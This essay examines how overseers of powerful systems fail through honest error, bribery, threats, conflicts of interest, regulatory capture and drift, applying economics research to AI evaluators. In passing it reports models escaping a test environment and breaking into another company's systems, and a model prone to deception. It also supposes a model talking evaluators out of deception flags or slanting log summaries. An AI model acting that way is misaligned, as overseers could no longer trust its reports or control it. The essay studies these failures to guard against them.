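# How overseers of powerful systems are corrupted, captured or worn down, and whether they can be made to resist

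## Who oversees powerful systems, and the ways overseers fail

Oversight means that one person or body checks the conduct of another on behalf of a third. Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and company auditors do this, as do the people who test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before it reaches the public. Someone has reason to influence each of them. Some overseers take bribes or give in to threats. Others come to share the outlook of the industry they watch, or lower their standards so slowly that nobody notices. Economists, psychologists and political theorists have studied these failures for decades, mostly in regulatory agencies, firms and public administration, and the same questions now arise for AI.

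### Three parties and a gap in knowledge

The principal is the party on whose behalf the overseer works, usually the public. The overseen party is the company, official or AI system being checked. The overseer examines that party's conduct and reports to the principal, or acts in the principal's name.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is an early formal treatment of this triangle. Its examples include shareholders who leave managers to supervise workers, governments whose defence departments watch contractors, and the economics profession, which relies on PhD advisers to vouch for their students. In each case the principal sees some kind of result, but the overseer knows more about the effort and quality behind it. Tirole distinguishes what people observe on the job from what they choose to report, and the principal receives only the report.

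One of his illustrations is a workshop where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner has to pay on delivery, before the faults show. The owner hires an engineer to count the faulty pieces in a sample and report the number. As long as the owner can see every payment among the three of them, the owner can get an honest report cheaply. The owner pays the engineer the same wage however many faults turn up, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and ties the worker's pay to the reported count.

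Each fault missing from the report is worth money to the worker, so if the worker can secretly reward the engineer for leaving faults out, the two can share the gain. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner observes only delivery and the engineer can always undercount, the reports become worthless and the owner does better not to hire an engineer. The result is less severe if the owner can observe something else that tracks quality, because the owner can then tie the engineer's pay to it. Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and managers found it very hard to learn from them what went on in the shops.

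Principals need overseers because they can't see everything themselves, and the same gap in knowledge makes overseers worth influencing. The more a principal relies on an overseer's report, the more important the overseer's job becomes and the more others can gain by influencing the overseer.

AI complicates oversight because an evaluator who tests a model is checking both a company and a system that can respond, and either can influence the verdict.

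### Who checks advanced AI

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how a system behaves over many tasks, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. To intervene, overseers need enough understanding to recognise trouble and the power to act on it. An overseer who has the responsibility but lacks that power gives everyone else an illusion of control.

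Their examples come mostly from AI in use, such as a radiologist correcting a machine's reading of a scan. For the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, five groups do the checking at the end of 2026:

- Human raters score or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on those scores.
- Company safety staff test models before release and can hold one back.
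- Boards and similar bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, stand above the staff and can hear concerns that managers have left unresolved.
- Outside evaluators and auditors, such as the research organisation METR, examine models and safeguards from a separate institution.
- Government bodies test models for the state. In the United States this falls to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department.

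Outside checks on AI developers are still limited. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two occasions on which evaluators worked inside a frontier developer with roughly an employee's access. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and a second group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The chief executives of both developers have since committed to hosting such evaluators, and an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But developers still mostly decide who gets access to their models and in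 what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head.

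### One decision, six ways to get it wrong

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety. Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in the headline, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether its own potentially dangerous product goes on sale.

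Suppose a developer has promised to release a new model only if it deceives the user in fewer than 2 percent of a set of test conversations, and an outside evaluator must certify whether it meets that limit. The model is in fact unfit for release. In each version of this case that follows, the evaluator certifies it anyway, and the public sees the same signed certificate.

In the first version, the evaluator makes an honest error. The evaluator runs the agreed conversations, counts 1 percent and signs. The model deceives people mainly during long, many-step jobs, and the test set contained none. The evaluator does not know that anything is wrong, and nothing has biased their judgement. Better tests or fuller access would have corrected the error. Charnock and colleagues report that the visiting investigators at OpenAI that summer could not question the model involved or look directly at the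 relevant infrastructure data. With gaps like these in their access, even the most scrupulous people make honest errors.

Bribery is different because the evaluator knows exactly what has happened. The evaluator counts 5 percent, an executive of the developer mentions a well-paid post that will be vacant in the spring, and the evaluator certifies the figure as 1 percent. A threat to end the evaluator's career would have the same effect. In either case, at least one other person also knows, and there may be a record of the true count.

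Suppose instead that nobody offers the evaluator anything, but the evaluator still owns shares in the developer from an earlier job. Several dozen of the test conversations are borderline, and the evaluator reads most of them in the model's favour. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest could bias the overseer's judgement. The evaluator knows about the shares but may not know how they affected the readings. The conflict would exist even if every reading had been fair, so finding one establishes only a risk of bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies. It recommends that lead auditors hold none directly in the company under audit, while other members of the team need only disclose theirs. A stricter rule would make it hard to find enough auditors.

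An evaluator with no shares in a company and no offers from it can still go wrong by following the rules. For example, a government agency might take the wording of its test protocol from an industry proposal that leaves out the conversations in which models do worst. The evaluator then applies the protocol correctly, and the model passes. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence turns policy against the public interest. The fault is in the rule, and the evaluator may not know about it. The officials who adopted the rule may not know either, if they thought the wording sensible.

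Critics have a related fear about CAISSI, that the government could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. ABC News reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Others expect the closer tie to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a third account, from a White House official, that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. None of this reporting identifies a finding that anyone changed. Political control is also different from control by industry, though industry can exert control through it.

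The fifth version can happen without any human wrongdoing. The evaluator has flagged forty conversations as deceptive and questions the model about them. The model gives a fluent explanation for each, such as that the user had asked for fiction or that the false statement was a reasonable guess. The explanations are wrong, but they convince the evaluator, who removes the flags. Someone persuaded in this way does not know it, because being misled by a good argument feels the same as learning something. The outcome resembles honest error, except that the mistake comes from the system being evaluated. Questioning the model further, the usual remedy for doubt, gives it more chances to persuade.

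The last failure is drift. The evaluator has certified this developer's models for years, and each time has become slightly more forgiving about what counts as deception. If at every release the evaluator counts a tenth fewer of the answers that would have counted the time before, then after seven such changes fewer than half still count (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and a model that would have scored 4 percent under the original standard scores 1.9 percent and passes. The evaluator doesn't notice because each change was so small. However, drift does leave evidence, since anyone who rescores the old conversations by the current standard will get lower deception scores.

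Of the six evaluators, only the one who took the bribe is certain to know that the certificate is false. An oath, a code of ethics or a resolve to be honest influences choices that people know they are making, so it helps most against bribery. A sincere overseer needs outside safeguards against the other failures, such as a better test, a second reader or a rule about shareholdings.

These categories can be hard to tell apart. During the investigation at OpenAI, there was so much material that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call such agents often unreliable, but do not suggest that they misled anyone. The evaluator in the example might use a similar helper, built on the developer's own model, that reads a million lines of logs and summarises a damning episode as routine. If the helper misread the episode, this is an honest error caused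 by a faulty tool. If training has left the model with a tendency to present its own conduct favourably, the system has persuaded the evaluator through a summary instead of a conversation. The evaluator would see the same summary either way. One way to distinguish the two would be to plant known incidents in the logs, some damning and some harmless, and see which ones the helper misses. Evenly spread misses would suggest unreliability, while misses concentrated among the damning incidents would suggest that the model favours itself. The test would fail if the model could recognise the planted incidents.

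### Who guards the guardians

The obvious response to a fallible overseer is to appoint another to watch the first, and the objection to this is ancient. In the sixth of the Roman poet Juvenal's *Satires*, in lines that many editors think a later writer added, friends advise a man to lock up his wife and put her under guard. The speaker asks who will guard the guards themselves, since the wife plans ahead and will start with them.

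In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasted Juvenal's line with one from Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, every guardian needs a further guardian, without end. Since there are only so many guardians, enforcement would seem impossible.

Hurwicz thought the conclusion too gloomy and offered several ways to stop the regress. Some people, whom he called intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in those below them. He believed such people were rare but did exist; Glaucon had in effect assumed that all guardians were intervenors. Where there are none, voters can serve as the top level because they can remove officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Ambition can also motivate officials to act against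 corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the second watching the first, the third watching the second, and the first watching the third.

As Hurwicz states, the circle of guards works only if being watched makes them behave truthfully. This is doubtful, since three guards who can watch one another can also collude. Appealing to voters is more reliable, but voters have to learn of the failure, and they can lack information about overseers just as overseers lack it about the systems they oversee. Voters cannot easily punish an official for neglecting a standard they have never seen. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and by August 2026 members of Congress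 were asking why. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that same month and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

In all these cases the overseer fails by letting someone else have their way. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Moral hazards in AGI development*, a short entry on the wiki Arbital, raises the possibility that the overseer becomes the danger. The entry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. By "moral hazard" Yudkowsky means that people who direct a very powerful AI may give in to the temptation to use it for ends the rest of humanity would call bad, such as making themselves absolute rulers. Economists usually use the term for taking risks when the harm would fall on others. He writes that anyone who proposes oversight as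 the cure should "think hard about moral hazard in the overseers", because a committee with authority over the programmers may acquire the same temptation, and its members may be less trustworthy than the programmers.

Yudkowsky sees this as a reason to want, eventually, an AI that no human commands and that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better, because this would shorten the time during which anyone faces the temptation. He adds that the first such system should not take this form, since the safety problems are far harder. He also argues that an AI that carries out limited tasks on human orders should act only when its programmers and overseers both agree, and that neither group should be able to bypass the other in practice. If the overseers could have the technology rebuilt within a month to obey only them, the programmers' consent would mean nothing.

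The evaluator in the running example already works under half of such a rule, with the power to stop a release but not to use the model. This removes most of the temptation Yudkowsky describes but none of the six failures above. Joint consent also has a weakness, as Tirole's workshop shows. It blocks a task only if one side opposes it, so it will not stop a task that harms the public if both sides gain from it.

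## Bribery and threats, and what it costs to turn an overseer

An evaluator might count 5 percent and certify 1 percent in return for a well-paid job. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how to make such bargains unattractive. Their main answer was to pay overseers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss any who take bribes, so that taking a bribe means risking a valuable job.

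### Pay, detection and the size of the bribe

Let w be the overseer's pay, v what the same person would earn elsewhere after dismissal, b the bribe on offer and p the chance of detection. Suppose that detection costs the overseer both the job and the bribe. An honest overseer receives w. A corrupt one receives w + b with probability 1 − p, and v with probability p. Honesty pays at least as well when

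w ≥ (1 − p)(w + b) + pv,

which rearranges to

p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p)b.

The left side is the pay premium the corrupt overseer can expect to lose, and the right side is the bribe they can expect to keep. For a bribe of $100,000 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the premium w − v has to be at least 0.9 × $100,000 / 0.1, or $900,000. This is the total for all the years of work the overseer would lose if dismissed. Over twenty years it comes to $45,000 a year, ignoring interest, which some agencies could afford. Overseers close to retirement have little future pay to lose, so their premium would have to be a pension they forfeit if dismissed.

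A job with a $900,000 premium would attract many applicants, and Becker and Stigler proposed to recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. Honest overseers would earn the fee back through their pay, and the public would pay little more than the market wage. The scheme works only if applicants can raise the fee.

The premium grows in proportion to the bribe. At the same detection rate, a $1 billion bribe requires a $9 billion premium, which is 900 times the annual budget of the American government's centre for testing AI models and more than anyone could pay as an entrance fee.

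| Chance of detection | Premium needed against a $100,000 bribe | Premium needed against a $1 billion bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $9 billion |
| 50% | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| 90% | about $11,000 | about $111 million |
| 99% | about $1,000 | about $10 million |

Few bribes come anywhere near a billion dollars, because the overseen party offers only as much as it needs to. But the premium has to exceed the largest bribe that party would offer, since it can keep raising the offer until the overseer does better by accepting. That bribe can be extremely large when a verdict decides whether a very valuable product goes on sale.

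A fine makes honesty cheaper. If a corrupt overseer also pays F on detection, the condition becomes

p(w − v + F) ≥ (1 − p)b.

Each dollar of fine replaces a dollar of premium, so against the $100,000 bribe a fine of $500,000 reduces the premium to $400,000, and a fine of $900,000 removes the need for one. But a fine can't take more than the overseer owns. In the billion-dollar case, fining someone their entire $2 million in assets still leaves a premium of $8.998 billion. Prison can deter people beyond what a fine can take, but sentences have a maximum too, and someone who already faces the maximum for a bribe of a million wouldn't face a longer sentence for taking a billion.

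Companies can pay much larger fines than individuals can. Suppose a false certificate is worth $1 billion to a developer, which loses that gain if the bribe is discovered. If one bribe in ten is discovered, a $9 billion fine reduces the developer's expected gain to zero (0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $9 billion), even before subtracting the bribe. A very large company could pay such a fine. It is less clear whether the threat of one would deter the executive who offers the bribe, because shareholders would bear most of the loss.

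### Paying for the unwelcome report

Becker and Stigler's scheme depends on catching overseers who take bribes. Another approach is to reward the overseer for reporting what the overseen party wants to suppress. In Tirole's workshop example, the owner loses the engineer's information once the worker can secretly share the gains from hiding faults with the engineer. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) worked out what it would cost to get that information back.

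Their model has a monopoly, a regulatory agency and Congress. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient. The firm knows which, and the agency sometimes finds out. If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, Congress pays the firm only what it needs. If the agency reports that it found nothing, an efficient firm can pass for an inefficient one and collect more than it needs. The excess is the firm's stake, S, and the most it would spend to have the evidence suppressed.

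Secret payments are wasteful. Cash brings a risk of prosecution, and an official would rather have the money than the dinners it buys. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. To keep the agency honest, Congress has to offer a reward R for the damaging report such that

(1 + λ)R ≥ S.

If the stake is $1 billion and the firm can deliver a bribe without waste, the reward is $1 billion. If the firm has to spend four dollars to deliver one dollar in bribes, a reward of $250 million is enough. Both sums are below the $9 billion premium because the scheme works even if nobody ever detects a bribe, but they are still far more than any agency pays its staff.

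Congress can also reduce the stake by changing the contract it offers to a firm that appears inefficient. The more of its own cost savings such a firm may keep, the more an efficient firm gains by posing as inefficient. In the model, Congress therefore moves this contract closer to plain reimbursement of costs. A truly inefficient firm then makes less effort to save, produces less and charges more. Nobody pays a bribe in this model, but the public is worse off than it would be if bribery were impossible. Laffont and Tirole suspected that most of the harm from collusion comes from rules and policies that exist to prevent it.

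Their model also gives a reason to doubt that rival lobbies cancel each other out. An interest group can influence the agency only by getting it to hide information from Congress, so groups that gain from disclosure, such as consumers who want more output, have no reason to try. Environmentalists who want less output, and so less pollution, do have a reason, because production is lower when Congress is uninformed. Their pressure adds to the firm's, and the more powerful they are, the more the firm earns. This result depends on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down.

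The model also assumes that the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and this assumption matters more for overseers in general. An overseer who can do both may respond to a large reward for damaging reports by fabricating them, or by demanding money from an innocent party not to. The evaluator with several dozen borderline conversations to classify can do both, so a $250 million reward for failing an AI model would lead evaluators to fail a great many of them.

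The overseen party can also bribe the overseer before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring. An AI evaluator, for example, could be paid to leave long, many-step tasks out of a test. It would then have no results from those tasks to conceal, and an investigator would find no discrepancy between the records and the certificate.

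Tirole identified one case in which secret payments do no harm. If the principal cares only about money and the overseer is indifferent to risk, the overseer can take on the entire gain or loss, and so would personally pay for any fault they hid. Becker and Stigler's second proposal, to give enforcers a share of the compensation due to victims, uses some of the same logic. Both schemes are limited, as fines are, by what the overseer can pay, and hardly anyone could cover the losses from a single failed bank.

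### When refusing has a price

Colombian judges and other officials fighting drug trafficking often received the message *plata o plomo* (silver or lead) in their first week in office. They could take the money or risk being shot. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models the effect of combining bribes and threats.

In their model a corrupt act has a cost c for the official, which may reflect conscience, the trouble of keeping it secret or the risk of discovery. A pressure group offers a bribe b and threatens a harm h. An official who gives in ends up with w + b − c, and one who refuses with w − h. The official gives in when

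b + h ≥ c.

A threat lowers the bribe needed from c, the official's cost of acting corruptly, to c − h, where h is the cost to the official of the threatened harm. If the corrupt act costs the official the equivalent of $100,000 and the official would pay $70,000 to escape the threat, the bribe only has to cover $30,000. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why special interests seem to spend so little on politics compared with what they get out of it.

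The official's pay, w, cancels out of this comparison because the official keeps the salary either way. If detection leads to dismissal, as in Becker and Stigler's scheme, pay matters again, and the condition for honesty becomes p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p)b + h. At a detection rate of one in ten, resisting a $100,000 threat with no bribe requires a pay premium, w − v, of $1 million. A bribe of the same size requires only $900,000, because the official might lose the bribe to detection but is certain to suffer the harm after refusing.

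Threats also take few resources, since a group doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. In June 2002 the guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 Colombian mayors. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead. In the model, when influence becomes cheaper, groups that had too little at stake to bother with bribes alone start to seek it too, so corruption becomes more common.

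Threats also affect who is willing to serve. In the model, the pressure group offers the smallest bribe that works, so an official who gives in ends up with the same payoff as one who refuses and suffers the harm, which is the wage minus the harm (w − h). People who can earn more than that in private work do not apply, so the ablest remaining applicant is less able than before. The model predicts no loss of honesty, because it assumes the group has all the bargaining power, which leaves honest and corrupt officials equally badly off. If officials could hold out for larger bribes, the post would be worth more to people willing to take them, and the pool of applicants would probably become less honest as well.

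Dal Bó and colleagues count smear campaigns and lawsuits as threats, along with violence. They describe how Argentine banks could easily take legal action against their regulators during the 2002 crisis. The president of the central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because he was struggling to recruit distinguished professionals. Congress refused and he resigned. In the paper's model, immunity reduces corruption where courts are bad at telling false accusations from true ones, because it mainly protects honest officials, but where courts are good at this, it mainly shelters corrupt ones. Researchers who face legal threats for probing AI models without permission are in a similar position to these regulators, and any law that shielded them would involve the same trade-off.

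Higher pay can make threats more likely. Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found in *Plata y Plomo* that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public procurement, and that criminal groups turned to violence against them. The improvement came from sitting politicians changing their behaviour rather than from better people entering office. An agency that raises pay without protecting its staff may therefore replace one form of pressure with another. Colombia's judicial employees seem to have seen their own position this way when they went on strike in 1989 and asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars instead of higher salaries.

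### Roads, hospitals and parking tickets

The theory predicts that more detection will reduce corruption. It might not if the auditors take bribes too, because extra audits would then only divide the money among more people. Olken tested this in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 per village. Before construction began, he told a random selection of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

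Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an estimate of the true cost. Engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and other staff asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during construction.

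In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages with it. The difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a broader measure that includes drains and retaining walls shows a statistically significant fall of 9.1 points. Both percentages depend on the estimate of normal losses, so the gap between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

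Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of the villages, but mostly things like missing receipts and badly run tenders, which don't prove a crime. Losing an election was a more realistic punishment. Olken estimates that about 6 percent of spending was missing in audited villages where the village head faced an election within two years. In the wage condition, p is the chance that a corrupt act leads to a penalty, which can be low even when an audit is certain.

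Some of the corruption may also have shifted to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project, a large increase given that only about 30 percent of all households had anyone employed there. Olken acknowledges that officials under scrutiny may simply have wanted workers they trusted, but he found some evidence of favouritism. For example, officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid work.

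He also tried having villagers monitor the officials, by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and, in some villages, anonymous comment forms. Overall theft barely changed, but theft of wages fell in villages that received only the invitations, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the data in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that these measures had a large effect in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They suggest that people take less trouble to watch officials when they expect an auditor to do it.

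Olken's experiment varied the chance of detection but not pay. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied both in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, where a crackdown began in 1996. They tracked the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies of uniform quality, because a hospital that pays more than usual for an identical product may be hiding a kickback. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose, but stayed 10 percent below their level before the crackdown.

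Higher wages made no difference during the first phase, when buyers could expect the most intense auditing, but were associated with lower prices later, at intermediate levels of auditing. This fits the wage condition well. Ordinary pay is enough to deter when detection is nearly certain, and no salary is enough when there is no detection, so raising pay makes a difference only between those extremes. The evidence is weaker than Olken's because the crackdown was not a randomized experiment, and other causes may have moved prices over the same months.

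Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied diplomats at the United Nations in New York, whose immunity let them ignore parking tickets until late 2002. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption left many more tickets unpaid than others, although all of them had the same incentive. Then the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and violations fell by about 98 percent. These results suggest that norms affect behaviour when there is no penalty, but that even a modest penalty can outweigh them. Because the study compares nationalities, it gives little help in predicting which individuals would refuse a bribe.

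### From village roads to billion-dollar verdicts

The sums in these studies are tiny compared with the value of a frontier AI model, but the wage condition depends on the size of the bribe relative to what the overseer stands to lose. At the rate Olken found in villages without the promised audit, about $2,400 would go missing from a typical project. A person in that part of Java typically spent about $15 a month, so this was more than thirteen years of one person's spending. For someone who spends $60,000 a year, the equivalent would be around $800,000. The officials and suppliers presumably had to share the money, so this comparison probably overstates what each of them gained. The Indonesian results may still be some guide to bribes of hundreds of thousands of dollars in a rich country, but they are a much weaker guide to bribes a thousand times larger.

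Detection may also get harder as stakes rise. Olken's auditors seem to have done their work reasonably honestly, since their scores agreed with those of his independent engineers, but no village could have offered them much. A company with a billion dollars at stake can pay for better concealment or try to bribe the auditors. It can also reward an auditor with a job two years later, which no inspection of the accounts would reveal. But a billion-dollar decision also attracts journalists, competitors and prosecutors who would never investigate a village road. None of the three field studies shows which of these effects is larger.

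If pay and personal fines cannot match the stakes, a regulator can try to make each verdict worth less, as Laffont and Tirole's Congress does with its contracts. A certificate that allowed a model on sale for three months would be worth less to its developer than a permanent one, so it would justify a smaller bribe. The developer would bear the cost of repeated testing and face uncertainty about the next verdict. Each test would also need a different evaluator, because a developer that expected to meet the same one again could buy all the certificates with one deal.

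## Conflicts of interest among overseers who depend on those they check

When a developer chooses its evaluator, pays the fee and decides whom to hire next year, the evaluator has a reason to please it. The developer may therefore get a favourable certificate without bribing anyone, and the arrangement is legal. Company auditors have long worked on these terms, and most plans for auditing AI developers adopt them too.

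Becker and Stigler's well-paid overseer stays honest for fear of losing the job. That works when the principal does the firing, but the same fear makes the overseer lenient when the overseen party does it. Suppose an audit earns the evaluator's firm a profit of $500,000 a year, and the developer renews the contract with probability 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.4 after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report then costs the firm (0.9 − 0.4) × $500,000, or $250,000, in expected profit for the next year alone. An investigator would find no bribe, because the money comes from ordinary audit fees.

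### Primary and secondary interests

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1993) gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, an article for doctors and medical researchers. He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have too much influence on a professional's judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. A secondary interest is anything else that might weigh on the decision, usually money, though it can be a career, a reputation or a friend's welfare.

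The secondary interest is usually legitimate. Doctors and auditors have to earn a living, and Thompson objected only to letting income outweigh the purpose of the job. He also thought that outsiders can rarely tell which motive lay behind a professional's decision, so rules have to address the situation rather than the motive. Anyone can establish a conflict from contracts and share registers, so pointing one out doesn't accuse the professional of dishonesty, and the professional can't refute it by claiming to be honest.

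Thompson argues that a conflict of interest is more dangerous when the secondary interest is larger and when the professional has more discretion. An evaluator who has to classify borderline cases, for example, has much more room to favour someone than one who only counts clear-cut failures.

### How honest auditors come to favour their clients

Suppose a test contains 1,000 conversations, of which 15 are plainly deceptive and 40 are borderline, and a model passes if fewer than 2 percent are judged deceptive. An evaluator who counts half of the borderline cases as deceptive finds 35 in total, or 3.5 percent, and the model fails. An evaluator who counts a tenth of them finds 19, or 1.9 percent, and the model passes. The second evaluator could defend each of those decisions and may believe they are all correct.

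In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that most audit bias arises without anyone deciding to cheat. They gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. Those who imagined the company as their client were on average 30 percent more likely to find that its accounts complied with the rules.

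The auditors in this study had no real client or fee, so imagining the role seems to have been enough to shift their judgements. But they also faced no risk of lawsuits or damage to their reputations, both of which give auditors reason to be careful in practice. The study is therefore better evidence of the bias itself than of its size in real audits.

### What disclosure does

The usual remedy is for the evaluator to disclose the shareholding or fee so that readers can adjust for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

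Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the students they advised didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when the experimenters told the students about it. The warned students discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. As a result, they made larger errors and earned less than students who had received no warning, while the advisers earned more.

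Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang found that disclosure made advice less biased when investors could also pay to punish their advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflicting incentive did so more often if they would otherwise have to disclose it. But disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an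 accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

Disclosure is therefore most useful before an audit, when an evaluator can still sell the shares or a regulator can still choose another evaluator. It is less useful to a member of the public reading the finished report, who cannot tell from the disclosure whether a figure of 1.9 percent should have been 2.1 or 3.5.

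### Random assignment in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the conflict of interest facing environmental auditors. After a court order in 1996, the state required yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a different system for two years from 2009, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They used a lottery to assign about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system.

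Auditors were assigned to those plants at random, so no plant could pick a lenient one. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set above the usual market price. Soon after the audits, technical staff from engineering colleges visited a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

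The researchers also took back-check readings at the other plants, which kept the old system, to learn what the auditors there should have found. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. The usual fee often didn't cover the cost of proper measurements, so some auditors may have taken none.

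Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared each one's reports across the two. This suggests that the new system changed how auditors behaved, rather than replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. This pattern makes sense because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for its environmental auditors generally.

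The researchers introduced the lottery, the pool and the back-checks together, so they couldn't measure how much each would achieve alone. Random assignment might do little without the back-checks, since an auditor with no client to please can still save effort by inventing the readings. The experiment also had an advantage that AI evaluation often lacks, because a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable number. Repeating an AI evaluation requires access to the same model, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn, and two careful evaluators can disagree over what counts as deception.

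### Who hires the AI auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal that would let some audit staff keep shares, contains several other safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between audit and industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that supervises company auditors, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal treats payment by the audited company as a problem and urges work on alternatives, but would let auditing start before one is adopted. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a secondary interest in the growth of auditing, though also the most experience of it.

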